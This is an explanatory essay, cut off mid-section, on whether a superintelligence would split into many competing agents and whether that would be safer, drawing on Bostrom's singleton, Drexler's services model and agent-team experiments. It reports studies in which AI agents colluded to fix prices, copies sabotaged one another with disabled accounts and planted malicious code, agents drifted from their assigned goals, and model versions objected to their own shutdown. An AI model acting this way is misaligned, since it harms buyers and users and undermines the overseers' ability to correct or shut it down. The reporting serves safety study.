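# Would a superintelligence split into many agents with separate interests, and would many be safer than one?

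## What is being asked, and the terms needed to answer it

A superintelligence is an AI system, or a group of AI systems, that far outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. An agent is a system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. Much of the early writing on the dangers of superintelligence described a single agent with one plan for the world and the power to carry it out. Other writers think that a superintelligence would have to divide its work among many agents, that these agents would come to want different things, and that humans would be safer among many AI agents than under one. Critics reply that the agents would stay united, that one system would defeat or absorb the rest, or that many competing agents would treat humans worse than a single one would.

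By late 2026, developers were already using teams of dozens to thousands of agents on problems that divide into parts, as OpenAI did with the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, according to *AI may have solved one of math's biggest puzzles, raising controversy* (Conover, 2026). Agents that serve different people also meet in products such as OpenAI's Dots, which give each person an agent in a space shared with teammates, as *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) describes.

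### Four claims

The hopeful view of many agents runs four claims together:

- Many agents solve hard problems better than one agent does.
- The agents come to have separate interests, so that one agent's success can be another's loss.
- They stay separate: no agent defeats the others, and they do not merge.
- The result is safer for humans.

Each of these can be true while the next is false. A team of agents may work very well without having conflicting interests. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a run in which 1,000 agents reproduced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. One lead agent divided a single task among 999 helpers, and no helper stood to gain from another's failure.

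Separate interests need not last, either. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) points to a long trend in human history from hunter-gatherer bands to chiefdoms, city-states and nation states. Most bands ended up inside some larger unit, even though neighbouring bands had plenty to fight over.

Agents that stay separate can still cause harm. States in an arms race keep their independence but spend heavily on weapons, even if no war comes. On a smaller scale, Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game in which three to eight AI agents acted as rival sellers with identical costs. In the textbook version of this game, the sellers undercut one another until the price falls to cost. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When they had no direct channel, they used a public listings board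 to match prices to the penny. Each seller still pursued its own profit, but the buyers got none of the protection that competition should give them.

### Two routes to many agents

A single system might divide itself for several reasons. Small specialised parts can need less computing power than one large system that handles everything, copies in several places can survive an accident that destroys one of them, and parts that are far apart cannot wait for instructions on every detail. A sub-agent is a part that works on a task set by the larger system. Sub-agents share an origin and usually start with a common purpose, so it is doubtful that they would develop separate interests unless something caused them to.

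There might also be many agents because rival companies or governments each build a powerful system. This could happen even if many agents don't work better than one. Separate interests would follow almost automatically, since each system would serve a different owner, although similar training could still leave the systems with much the same values. The main question is whether they would stay separate. The leading system might overpower the others, or all of them might strike a bargain and act together from then on.

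The fact that a thousand copies work well together under one lead is no evidence that several independent powers would hold each other in check. An argument that starts from the efficiency of teams and concludes that there would be a balance of power therefore has to explain how the first leads to the second. Mixed cases are also possible, and perhaps most likely, with a few rival systems each divided into many sub-agents.

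### Values, assigned goals and interests

Agents that "want different things" may differ in their values, their assigned goals or their interests. An agent's values are what it pursues across tasks, whatever its current instructions, and in today's systems they come largely from training. An assigned goal is the job someone has given it for now. Its interests are the outcomes that would help or hinder its pursuits, and they depend on its circumstances as well as on its values and assigned goal.

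Agents with identical values can have opposed interests. Anthropic told three copies of the same model to rewrite the same program on a shared machine, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. With every model tested, the copies soon treated one another as saboteurs. They disabled each other's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly killed competing processes, and planted malicious code disguised as another agent's work. In some runs, the agents worked out that the others were following conflicting instructions, agreed to a truce, cleaned up, and asked for a human to step in. A human could end this conflict by choosing one language, but if the conflict had come from different values, a new instruction would not have removed its cause.

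Copies that run the same code can also come into conflict if their goal refers to the agent itself. Suppose two copies divide a fixed stock of computing power *R*, so that one holds *r* and the other holds *R − r*. If each aims to maximise its own share, every unit that one gains is a unit the other loses. They would have no reason to fight if each aimed instead to maximise the pair's total, which is *R* however they split it.

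Agents with different values do not necessarily conflict. An agent that designs drugs and an agent that trades shares may have little in common and still both need the power grid to stay up.

### The singleton

Most of this debate relies on the term "singleton", which Bostrom defines in the same note, written in 2005 and published in 2006, as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". He says such an agency could prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and exert effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. In a multipolar world, by contrast, several agents hold comparable power and none can overrule the rest.

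A singleton need not be a machine or a single mind. It could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine that nobody else was strong enough to thwart. An alliance would also qualify if its members settled matters jointly and nobody could defy the result. Bostrom also allows for a moral code that requires its followers to favour one another. Once enough people follow such a code and can check who else does, holdouts gain by joining, and the code may spread until it governs conduct worldwide. A government of all the Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies lay within reach.

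Bostrom writes that a singleton "need not be monolithic" and could contain an enormous variety of agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does. The number of agents in a world therefore does not determine whether it is a singleton. Ten billion AI agents under one enforcer make a singleton, but a world with only two undivided systems is multipolar if neither can overrule the other.

This means that agents who "stay separate" need separate power as well as separate interests if they are to make humans safer by checking one another. Citizens keep their separate interests under a government, but they cannot individually overrule it. Similarly, a superintelligence with an active internal market of sub-agents would not provide this check if one part could shut down all the others. The situation would also not be easy to recognise from inside. Bostrom imagines a machine singleton that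 increases its own internal diversity because this serves its goals, and that is almost undetectable in daily life while it enforces a few background conditions.

Bostrom thought it more likely than not that life originating on Earth would eventually form a singleton, and that a singleton could be good, bad or neutral.

### Comprehensive AI Services

Whether one AI rules or many compete, each is an agent whose goals outlast the task at hand. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued that advanced AI need not contain any such agents. His alternative, Comprehensive AI Services, is a pool of services that each perform a bounded task. Together they cover almost everything a superintelligence could do, including developing new services.

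Translation is one of Drexler's main examples. A translator takes in a text, produces a translation and is finished. Deep knowledge of history, psychology or chemistry would improve the result, but the task doesn't require gathering resources or resisting a shutdown. Drexler treats AI improvement the same way. One service proposes a design, others build and test it, and each job has an end. AI as a whole could then improve very fast without any single system rewriting itself.

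This conflicts with a common assumption in AI safety that any group of highly capable rational agents will in effect behave as one large agent with one goal. The assumption draws support from the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. Under the theorem, an agent whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions must choose as if it maximised the expected value of some utility function, a numerical score for outcomes. Drexler replies that the conditions can be very easy to meet. An agent that acts only once cannot contradict itself, so it meets them however much knowledge goes into the act, and meeting them does not give it plans for the future. The theorem is also about a single agent, and there is no standard way to add up the utilities of several. Game theory has well-known cases in which rational agents all end up worse off than they could have been. Services can also be designed to work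 against each other, with one proposing a plan and another looking for its flaws. A service that is a fixed function, always giving the same output for the same input, cannot negotiate a secret deal.

If Drexler is right about the parts of a superintelligence, they would have little reason to come into conflict, because a system whose only task is to translate a page has no interest in what happens afterward. Safety would come from the limits on each task, and a balance of power would matter much less.

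Drexler did not think such limits would hold by themselves. Services could be combined into a full agent, and he called the unintended emergence of troublesome agents "a real concern", given that evolution produced powerful agents from much simpler ancestors. Part of his reasoning has also held up poorly. He expected the pressure for efficiency to remove skills that a task does not need. Instead, one general-purpose language model now translates, writes code and plans, so the limits on a job come mostly from the assignment and only slightly from the model's abilities. Personal agents such as Dots, which work on one person's behalf, are closer to the standing agents that he hoped to do without. His services model still describes much everyday AI use, and it remains a possible way to build more capable systems.

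### One agent or many?

Some disagreements over whether a superintelligence would split are about how to count agents. Three questions settle most cases. There is also a formal test for a collective agent, which is a group whose behaviour makes most sense as pursuing goals of the group as a whole.

The parts share a goal if none of them would accept a worse result for the whole in exchange for a better one for itself. They share information only if what one part learns reaches the others in time to affect what they do. When the parts disagree, one of them may be able to overrule the others, a fixed rule such as a vote may decide, or only force may settle it.

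It helps to ask the questions separately, because a lack of information can look like a conflict of interests from outside. Paliskara and colleagues built four environments in which simulated users had to share something, such as a compute budget or the money for a group food order. In all four, the group did worse when each user had their own agent than when one agent served everyone. In the food orders, requiring agents to read their messages before ordering rescued more failed orders than rerunning them did, so some of those failures came from unread messages rather than divided loyalties.

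Suppose two computers, one on Earth and one on Mars, run the same program. A radio signal takes roughly 3 to 22 minutes to travel between them, depending on where the planets are. The computers share a goal if the program aims at, say, the total output of both sites. If it aims at the survival of "this computer", they are potential rivals, like the two copies that have a fixed stock of computing power to divide.

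The computers on Earth and Mars are two agents for quick decisions and close to one agent for slow ones, because only slow decisions leave time to share information. When a valve fails on Mars, the computer there has to act within seconds, before the news reaches Earth. When the decision is about next year's building work, the two computers can exchange everything they know many times before either has to choose.

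The two computers may still reach different conclusions because they observe different things. The program may include a rule that gives Earth the final decision, and as long as the Mars computer follows it, the two act as one after a delay. But the rule alone gives Earth less control than the ability to enforce it would. If the Mars computer stopped complying, Earth could withhold supplies or send a ship, but the ship would take months to arrive.

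The delay is probably the least important feature of the example, though it is the most striking. Navies once sent captains out of reach of orders for months at a time and remained single powers, because the captains served the same crown and could expect a court martial if they disobeyed. If the two computers have no common goal, they have separate interests. If Earth also has no way to make Mars comply, they have separate power too, even if their code is still identical.

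## Judging whether many agents solve hard problems better than one

A team of agents can beat a single agent by finishing sooner, costing less, or solving a problem that the single agent could never solve. A team can have one of these advantages without the others. A hundred agents usually use far more computing power than one, so a team may win only because it used more. Much of the disagreement over whether many agents solve hard problems better than one comes from people treating evidence of speed as evidence of ability.

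### Reasons to divide the work

Several agents can search in parallel. If each attempt at a problem independently succeeds with probability *q*, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. With *q* at 1%, a hundred attempts give a 63% chance of success, and a thousand make success nearly certain. But someone has to recognise the successful attempt, which is easy for a proof that a computer can check and hard for a business plan. The attempts also have to be independent, because agents that all have the same blind spot will fail for the same reason.

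Limited working memory is another reason. A language model can take in only so much text at once, and the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Anthropic published in September 2026, is 13 million lines long. If agents divide such a project, each can fill its memory with one part and specialise in it. Copies of one model start with identical skills, so they specialise mainly through what they read and the tools they build. Information may also be too bulky to send elsewhere, or an agent may have to act on it before a reply could arrive, as with the failing valve on Mars.

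Dividing work among agents also loses information. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* that a single agent can consult everything it has done so far, while the members of a team have to compress what they know into messages. A superintelligence with a much larger working memory would have less need to divide any given problem, though it might also take on problems too big for that memory.

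### Diverse solvers and identical copies

Lu Hong and Scott Page proved the best-known theorem in favour of teams in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004). Their model has a finite set of possible solutions, each with a value, and one of them is the best. A solver starts at some solution and moves to better ones until it can find no more. Another member of the team then continues from there, and the team stops when no member can improve on the result. A solver's ability is the average value it reaches alone, over all starting points.

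The theorem rests on four assumptions:

- A solver never moves to a worse solution, and it stays at the best one once it gets there.
- No solver reaches the best solution from every starting point.
- For every solution short of the best, some solver in the population can improve on it.
- One solver has higher ability than all the others.

Under these assumptions, Hong and Page showed that for some team sizes, a team drawn at random from a large enough pool will almost surely beat an equally large team of the pool's best individuals.

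A small example shows how a weaker solver can help. A problem has four possible solutions, worth 1, 2, 3 and 4. Solver A can get from 1 or 3 to 4 but cannot improve on 2, so its average over the four starting points is 3.5. Solver B can get from 2 to 4 but cannot improve on 1 or 3, so its average is 3. Two copies of A still get stuck at 2 and average 3.5, but A and B together reach 4 from every starting point.

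The mathematician Abigail Thompson criticized the theorem in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014). The theorem requires a pool so large that it contains many copies of every solver, so the team of "best individuals" consists entirely of copies of the single best solver and does no better than that solver alone. The random team is large enough that, for any solution short of the best, it includes someone who can improve on it, so it always succeeds. The theorem therefore compares one fallible solver with a team that cannot fail, which is little evidence about how a random team would do against a team of *different* experts. The model also assumes that communication takes no time or effort and that every solver can tell which of two solutions is better, which is often the difficult part of a hard problem.

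For AI, though, teams of copies are common in practice, not just a quirk of the proof. When Anthropic started 30 agents at once on the same model and asked them to build a game together, 18 gave their branch of the code the same name. In another run, each agent could build anything impressive, and over half chose one of two kinds of program. Agents with similar projects then ran into similar failures, although they could talk to one another. Copies do vary somewhat because of chance and differences in what they have read, and developers can make them vary more by giving them different instructions. Without that effort, a thousand copies probably amount to far fewer than a thousand independent attempts.

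### The argument from social intelligence

Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) argue in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence* that intelligence grows by becoming social. They point out that major transitions in the history of life, from multicellular life to cultural evolution, were highly social, and they expect the next leap in intelligence to be social too. They think artificial general intelligence may arrive through "societies of agents whose collective capacities exceed those of any one model". The patchwork AGI hypothesis similarly holds that general ability first appears across a network of narrower systems.

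*Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future* (Holme, 2026) is a sceptical reply to an earlier essay that made the same case. Holme treats the predicted breakthrough of collective superintelligence as an AI-industry narrative that leading journals like to promote. Holme traces this narrative to an analogy with humanity, which can solve problems that no individual can.

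The analogy is weakest where people had no alternative to cooperation. They could not bring more thinking to a problem by enlarging their brains a thousandfold or merging their memories. An AI developer can train a larger model or let one model think for longer, as well as use more agents. Human history is good evidence that a group can outperform its members, but much weaker evidence that it will outperform a single system with the same resources. The case for groups would become stronger if larger models and longer thinking stopped improving results, because extra computing power would then have fewer other uses.

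### The cost of coordination

Some parts of a job cannot start until others have finished. Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, gives the limit that this places on speed. Let *p* be the share of a job that *n* agents can divide among themselves. If one agent needs one unit of time for the whole job, the team needs 1 − *p* for the part that has to happen in sequence and *p*/*n* for the rest. The speed-up is

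*S* = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*n*)

Suppose 95% of the work can be divided among agents. Ten agents would finish 6.9 times as fast as one, and a hundred would finish 16.8 times as fast. A thousand would finish only about 19.6 times as fast, because 1 / (0.05 + 0.95/1000) = 19.6. The speedup can't exceed 20, because the remaining 5% of the work takes the same time however many agents there are.

Amdahl's law also assumes that coordination takes no time. If each agent instead adds 0.001% of the job's original length in messages, waiting and merging, the speed-up peaks at about 17.8, with roughly 300 agents. A thousand agents reach 16.4, and 10,000 reach only 6.7, slightly less than a team of ten. Coordination time grows faster still if every agent has to talk to every other, because ten agents form 45 pairs and a thousand form 499,500.

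A team can get around this ceiling in two ways. It can take on a bigger job, such as checking a thousand programs for errors instead of ten, so that the sequential part is a smaller share of the work. It can also reorganise the work so that less of it has to happen in sequence. Either way, the law only limits speed. A single agent could finish the same fixed job if it had about twenty times as long and did not lose track of what it was doing.

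### Which tasks gain from a team

Kim, Gu and colleagues ran the most careful comparison so far of teams with single agents. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, in 260 combinations of model, task set and team structure. Each model worked alone and in four kinds of team. In the first, agents worked in isolation and a final step simply joined their outputs. In the second, a coordinator assigned the work and checked it. In the third, agents debated as equals. The fourth combined a coordinator with some direct contact between agents. Prompts, tools and total computing budget stayed the same, so the members of a team had to share the computation that a single agent could use alone.

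The table gives a single agent's average success rate and the relative change when a team did the tasks instead. For instance, an 80.8% increase from 34.9% means a success rate of 63.1%.

| Task | Success of one agent | Change with a team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% to +80.8% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% to +9.2% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | −19.2% with a coordinator; +1.7% with isolated agents |
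| Repairing software | 52.2% | −14.9% to −2.1% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% to −39.1% |
| Office tasks with many tools | 62.9% | −11% to +5.6% |

Across all the tasks and teams, the average change was −0.3%.

The financial tasks divided naturally. One agent could read the news about a merger, another could read the company's regulatory filings, and a third could study the effect on its operations. A single agent had to do these one at a time and covered each thinly. The Minecraft tasks were short chains of steps. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A team assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to three different agents and spent its budget on messages between them, although the lookup was instant and every agent could already see the inventory.

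How often a single agent succeeded was the most reliable predictor of whether a team would help. Kim and colleagues estimate that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time, and this rule was right for 94% of the model and task combinations in the software and command-line tests. The averages in the table fit the rule less well. One kind of team helped a little on office tasks, where single agents were well above the threshold, and teams gained almost nothing on command-line tasks, where single agents were well below it. The 2026 journal version by Kim, Gu and colleagues, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, calls the threshold "a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle".

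Better models will make teams obsolete for any fixed set of tasks, since a better model passes the 45% threshold on more of them. People have sometimes concluded that teams will become obsolete in general, but the claim at issue is about hard problems, where a single agent usually fails. However good models become, some problems will probably remain below the threshold, and teams may help with those that divide well.

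Kim and colleagues also estimated how far mistakes spread, putting "error amplification" at 17.2 for isolated agents and 4.4 for teams with a coordinator that checked the work. These figures estimate, from records of the agents' work, how much extra effort coordination failures caused, not how many more wrong answers the agents gave. Measured by failed tasks, the increase was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times. Once the analysis accounted for other features of the teams, amplification by itself no longer predicted success. Preferring a team that checks its work is still reasonable, but checking improved the results less than the ratio between the two figures suggests.

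The experiments are limited as evidence about a superintelligence. The models date from 2025, no team had more than nine agents, and the average trial used 4,800 tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. Kim and colleagues found that conversation turns increased faster than the number of agents, and concluded that beyond three or four agents, each has too little left for its own reasoning. That conclusion depends on the fixed budget. It doesn't apply directly to a developer willing to pay for each additional agent, or to a team whose members leave notes in a shared database instead of talking to everyone.

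### Tasks in which agents rely on one another

Anthropic's August 2026 study of multi-agent systems includes tasks that required very different amounts of cooperation. In the task that required the least, 45 agents looked for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects, sharing a forum and reviewing one another's findings. For comparison, Anthropic assigned parts of the code to other agents, which worked independently. With Claude Mythos Preview, the cooperating agents found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens (about 10 per million), and the independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million (about 3 per million).

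Much of that advantage came from freedom to choose where to look. Roughly half of the flaws the cooperating team found lay outside the areas that the independent agents were told to search, and within those areas the two methods found similar numbers of flaws per token. But the team did learn to specialise, and its agents built tools for themselves. The two methods had only 12 flaws in common, so running both found more than either did alone. The task was easy to share because an agent that missed a flaw did not spoil the other agents' work.

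Building a game was harder. Anthropic gave teams of 10 to 80 agents twelve hours to make a text-based fantasy game that people could play in a browser. All the games were bad; they did not run at human speed, and players could not understand the controls. Giving the agents fixed roles, a chief executive or only an instruction to form teams made little difference. As teams grew, the share of proposed changes that made it into the final program fell, most steeply for the older models. In teams of 80, two of those models proposed 876 and 980 changes and completed few of them, often because the changes conflicted.

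Two newer models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, avoided most of these conflicts because each agent kept to its own files and hardly worked with the others. Only Sonnet 5, the most recent model in the test, combined a high rate of completed changes with substantial work on shared files. So a high completion rate may show only that the agents avoided working on the same files.

A team can do much better at software when the goal comes with a clear test. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes how 16 agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler (a program that translates code into machine instructions) for about $20,000. The compiler could build the core of the Linux operating system on three types of processor. Agents can check for themselves whether Linux builds, but they have no comparable test for whether a game is fun.

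In the third experiment, groups of four agents had to choose between two options, such as job candidates or properties. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, while further facts held by individual agents favoured the right one. The agents discussed the options and then voted. Groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, but groups running other models did so 17% to 36% of the time, which is worse than chance. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. The groups tended to base their choices on what everyone already knew, much as human groups do in similar experiments.

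Dividing the information only did harm here, because one agent could easily have held it all. The result shows that a team can fail even when its members hold the right facts between them. We can't infer from it how a team would compare with a single agent that lacks most of the facts, which is the realistic alternative when there is too much information, or it is too widely spread, to gather in one place.

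Better models may close much of this gap. In *The Dot and the Swarm*, Mollick (2026) had expected that people would need to design teams of agents as carefully as they design companies, but he now thinks AI can learn to organise work just as it learns other skills. The jump from at most 36% to 85% in the voting experiment fits that view. Anthropic is more cautious and concludes that greater intelligence does not naturally lead to coordination. The game experiment partly supports this caution, since several of the newer models completed more work without learning to share it.

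### Large teams in mathematics

Mathematics suits large teams of agents unusually well. A big theorem can be split into smaller ones, and a proof-checking program such as Lean can test each step, so agents don't have to trust one another's proofs. Even so, Anthropic's first attempts at a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem failed. The agents made some early progress but soon lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively.

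The effort succeeded after Anthropic moved the agents to Prove2Me, a platform built around a shared graph that links each statement to the smaller statements its proof depends on. An agent could look up which pieces were ready to work on. According to DAPLab (2026), a group at Columbia University, contributors could also search existing results in ordinary language and reuse a theorem instead of proving it again. With this support, dozens of agents finished in 11 days and used about six billion output tokens.

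Lean can confirm that a proof is valid, but not that the statement is worth trying to prove. Other agents therefore usually checked a statement before anyone worked on it, and according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, this caught several false statements early. In one case, a second agent's review helped even though both agents ran on the same kind of model. The first agent had expected a lemma, or intermediate result, to take days. The second saw that the proof would need a theorem that the project had rated at months of work, then found a shortcut for the case that Fermat's theorem required.

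In the later run that Martin describes, 1,000 agents finished in 28.7 hours, about nine times as fast as the first run. They worked without Prove2Me or a human to direct them, claiming tasks and sharing notes through an ordinary database. The number of agents explains only part of the speedup, because the second team also used a newer model and started with a list of 60 statements to prove, a one-sentence sketch of the route and 47 lemmas that the first team had already proved.

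The first team wrote about 23 million tokens an hour. The second, with perhaps ten to forty times as many agents, used a third as many tokens in about a ninth of the time, which works out at roughly 70 million an hour. On these figures, the extra agents account for roughly a threefold gain in speed. The rest of the ninefold difference in time reflects the saving in text, which could easily have come from the better model and the supplied lemmas.

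Both Fermat teams were checking mathematics that humans already understood, but the Navier–Stokes problem was open. The question was whether the equations allow speeds in a fluid to grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how a group of around 10,000 agents proved that they do, 88 hours after the first agents started. The agents sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion output tokens. The average of around 13 million tokens per agent was thousands of times the budget of a whole team in the experiments by Kim and colleagues. Each agent sent only about three messages an hour, so communication was a small part of the work.

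OpenAI's staff did some of the organising. They asked some groups for a proof and others for a disproof, and encouraged the groups to try different approaches. Later they used another AI tool to gather the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on. The group that found the answer had received such guidance. Teams of copies tend to have the same ideas, and these steps helped with that weakness.

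OpenAI executives said the cost was in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion output tokens OpenAI used on all the problems it attempted would have cost $15 million at public prices for GPT-6 Astra, a weaker model. At the same rate, the tokens used on Navier–Stokes would have cost about $6.5 million.

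OpenAI's success with 10,000 agents on Navier–Stokes doesn't show that one agent would have failed. OpenAI published no comparison with a smaller team that had the same model and budget, so nobody knows how many agents the problem needed. The model was also new and far stronger than its predecessors, and OpenAI replaced it with a further trained version during the effort. Nearly 100 agents, working for about 50 hours, settled a related major open problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. OpenAI then gave that solution to the agents working on Navier–Stokes.

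### Speed and ability

Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, argues that adding agents increases speed much more than it increases intelligence, by which he means the ability to solve harder problems. He thinks gains on harder problems shrink very quickly as teams grow and may stop altogether. The gains he finds in the available experiments are much smaller than those often assumed in forecasts of an intelligence explosion, where huge numbers of AI researchers working in parallel produce correspondingly rapid progress. He doubts that even billions of copies of today's models would keep making breakthroughs on the hardest problems, but says that he has less experimental data than he would like and that the returns could change.

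The evidence above mostly supports him on diminishing returns. In the Fermat runs, output per hour grew far more slowly than the number of agents, and the experiments by Kim and colleagues found no average gain from teams at a fixed budget. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 475* that, according to the philosopher Toby Ord, a team of four agents needs about twice as many tokens as a single agent to perform equally well, but can finish in half the time. Using ten times as many agents achieves only as much as giving one agent three to five times as many tokens.

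If that pattern continued, 10,000 agents would do the work of between 81 and 625 agents with perfect division of labour (3⁴ and 5⁴), and a million would do the work of between about 700 and 16,000. Nobody has tested whether it continues that far. Much of the added labour would be lost, but total output would keep growing. Ord had hoped for a lower figure because he thinks returns this high could make an intelligence explosion more likely. He and Naam both think returns diminish, but they disagree about whether this happens fast enough to matter.

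The distinction between speed and ability also becomes less clear on long problems. On Ord's figures, a single agent would have needed between ten months and six years to match the 88-hour Navier–Stokes effort, assuming it could stay on track for that long. A developer would probably have abandoned the run or replaced the model before then. If a problem takes one agent years and a team days, only the team is likely to solve it, even if no member of the team is cleverer than the single agent.

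Search has a similar effect when each attempt has a small chance of success. If an agent has a one-in-a-million chance of finding the crucial idea, 10,000 independent attempts raise the chance to about 1%, and a million raise it to about 63%. If the idea is wholly beyond the model, the chance stays at zero however many copies run. Naam's argument is strongest for problems that need ideas beyond the model, but it's hard to know in advance which problems those are. It is weaker for problems such as Navier–Stokes, where a strong model had some chance of success and a computer could check the answer.

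A superintelligence would therefore have good reason to use many agents when time was short, or when a problem was easy to divide and the answers were easy to check. It would have much less reason to make those agents independent. In the large teams that succeeded in mathematics, members shared a goal and could build on one another's results. Anthropic's first Fermat team stalled when it lost track of the common project.

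## Judging whether the parts would come to want different things

The teams that succeeded in mathematics started with a common goal and finished within two weeks. A superintelligence might keep its parts running for years, at distant sites and on very different work. Five things could drive those parts into conflict: different information, tasks they come to treat as ends in themselves, goals that refer to "me" or "here", learning after copying, and slow communication. Some of these can change what an agent values. Others only cause conflict between agents that still care about the same outcome, and such conflicts are easier to end.

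### Different information

Suppose a system wants as much electricity as possible and can afford only one of two new types of reactor. One part has studied reactor A and gives it a 70% chance of working. It knows little about B, so it gives B 50%. Another part has studied B and gives B 70% and A 50%. Each part asks for the whole budget because it thinks its choice would best serve their common goal.

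If the parts share a goal, pool their evidence and reason about it in the same way, they will reach the same estimates and make the same choices, such as which reactor to support. If they still disagree once they have the same evidence, their goals probably differ. But they can't always pool their evidence in time, and a part that is sure of its own plan could do serious damage while pursuing the shared goal, for instance by shutting down a project it wrongly thinks is a waste.

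### Tasks that become ends

A system may tell one of its parts to earn money for some purpose, and the part may keep earning money after the purpose is gone. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, looked for early signs of this. They put language models in charge of a simulated investment fund whose lasting goal was to reduce the carbon emissions of the companies it owned. They told each model to pursue profit until the fund reached a set size, and then to return to reducing emissions.

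The models drifted further from the emissions goal the longer the profit phase lasted. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 simulated quarters, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept to the goal almost perfectly after 64. Models failed to sell their old high-emission shares more often than they bought new ones. When staff and clients also sent messages pressing for profit, GPT-4o mini usually described its own goal as something close to profit.

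Two further tests suggest that GPT-4o mini's drift has a simpler cause than a new value. Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with meaningless filler of the same length, and most of the drift disappeared. Then they kept the messages the model had received but replaced its replies with random text. Drift increased with the number of random replies, so the models were probably imitating whatever pattern their earlier replies had set. Most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant. If this explanation is right, starting with a fresh record would end the drift, which would not happen if the model had acquired a new value.

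Newer models do better in the same simulation. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) told them to pursue profit, then pressed them for 30 quarters to prioritise cutting emissions instead. Only GPT-4o mini drifted from its goal. But when other models took over a fund that GPT-4o mini had moved away from its assigned goal, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift and generally took it further. Across all the takeover tests, only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted continuing the drift.

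Menon and colleagues also changed the goal in the instructions from profit to emissions after 15 quarters. Qwen3-235B kept pursuing profit, as did Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning. Claude usually switched with extended reasoning, and the GPT and Gemini models switched reliably.

The takeover result matters for teams because agents in a team often continue one another's work. If one agent drifts from its goal and the next inherits its record, the error spreads. The agents may then agree with one another while none of them pursues the goal humans set. This drift is dangerous, but it doesn't divide a superintelligence into agents with separate interests.

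Goal drift may not involve values at all. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) distinguishes two failures that both go by that name. In one, the goal drops out of the text the model is currently reading. In the other, the goal is still there, but the model loses track of which object the goal is about. Either failure can be hard to catch in time because, as *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out, drift builds up gradually from actions that each look plausible.

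Both fund experiments used models from 2024 and 2025. Today's agents are much more capable and work for much longer, so the measured rates are a poor guide to how often current agents drift.

### Goals that refer to "me" or "here"

Identical copies, like the computers on Earth and Mars, can be rivals if their goal refers to "this computer". Checking the copies for errors would not reveal the problem, because their instructions match exactly.

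In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) investigated what happens when models have different ideas of what "I" means. They took five models with publicly available weights (the numbers that training produces) and trained several versions of each on 1,200 questions and answers about identity. Each version learned a different meaning of "I": its weights, the process running at that moment, the whole family of models, a goal, or a set of preferences. The training answers expressed no wishes or value judgements.

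The researchers then described a plan to shut the model down and give its work to an identical copy. The original models approved the plan 47% of the time. Approval fell to 11% in versions that identified with the running process and rose to between 74% and 95% in versions that identified with something a copy could share.

Those were answers to hypothetical multiple-choice questions, and no model had a chance to resist a real shutdown. Still, training on material that only described what the model was changed which losses it objected to. Developers could therefore unintentionally produce copies that care about their own survival, and such copies would have a reason to compete.

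An agent that cares about itself also has a reason to prevent conflict among its copies before making them. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, considers emulations, which are software models of individual human brains. Suppose emulation A creates B and C and cares about both equally. A will probably get more of what it wants if B and C also care equally about each other, so it would want to change their motives accordingly. This works only if A foresees the problem and knows how to change motives reliably.

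### Learning after copying

Copies that start out identical will have different experiences. Most current agents keep the same weights while they work, and learn by writing notes that they read later. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how such notes can make an agent drift from its instructions, as biases accumulate in memory and repeated summaries lose detail. If each summary kept 95% of the conditions attached to a goal, 36% would remain after twenty summaries. Two copies would probably lose different conditions, so they could end up with different versions of the goal even though their weights were still the same.

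Returning an agent to its original behaviour may require clearing its memory as well as restoring its original description of itself. *Layered Mutability* (2026) reports a small test on one model in which restoring the description alone did not bring the behaviour back. The agent had kept 50 items of memory from the period when the description was different, and its answers remained almost as far from the originals as they were before the description was restored. The test measured how much the meaning of the answers had changed, which is only loosely related to the agent's goals.

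Agents that change their weights as they learn would be harder to keep alike. If one copy trained for years as a surgeon and another as a trader, they might still have the same values, but nobody could confirm this by comparing their weights. The weights would differ in millions of places, mostly because of what the copies had learned about surgery and trading.

### Slow communication

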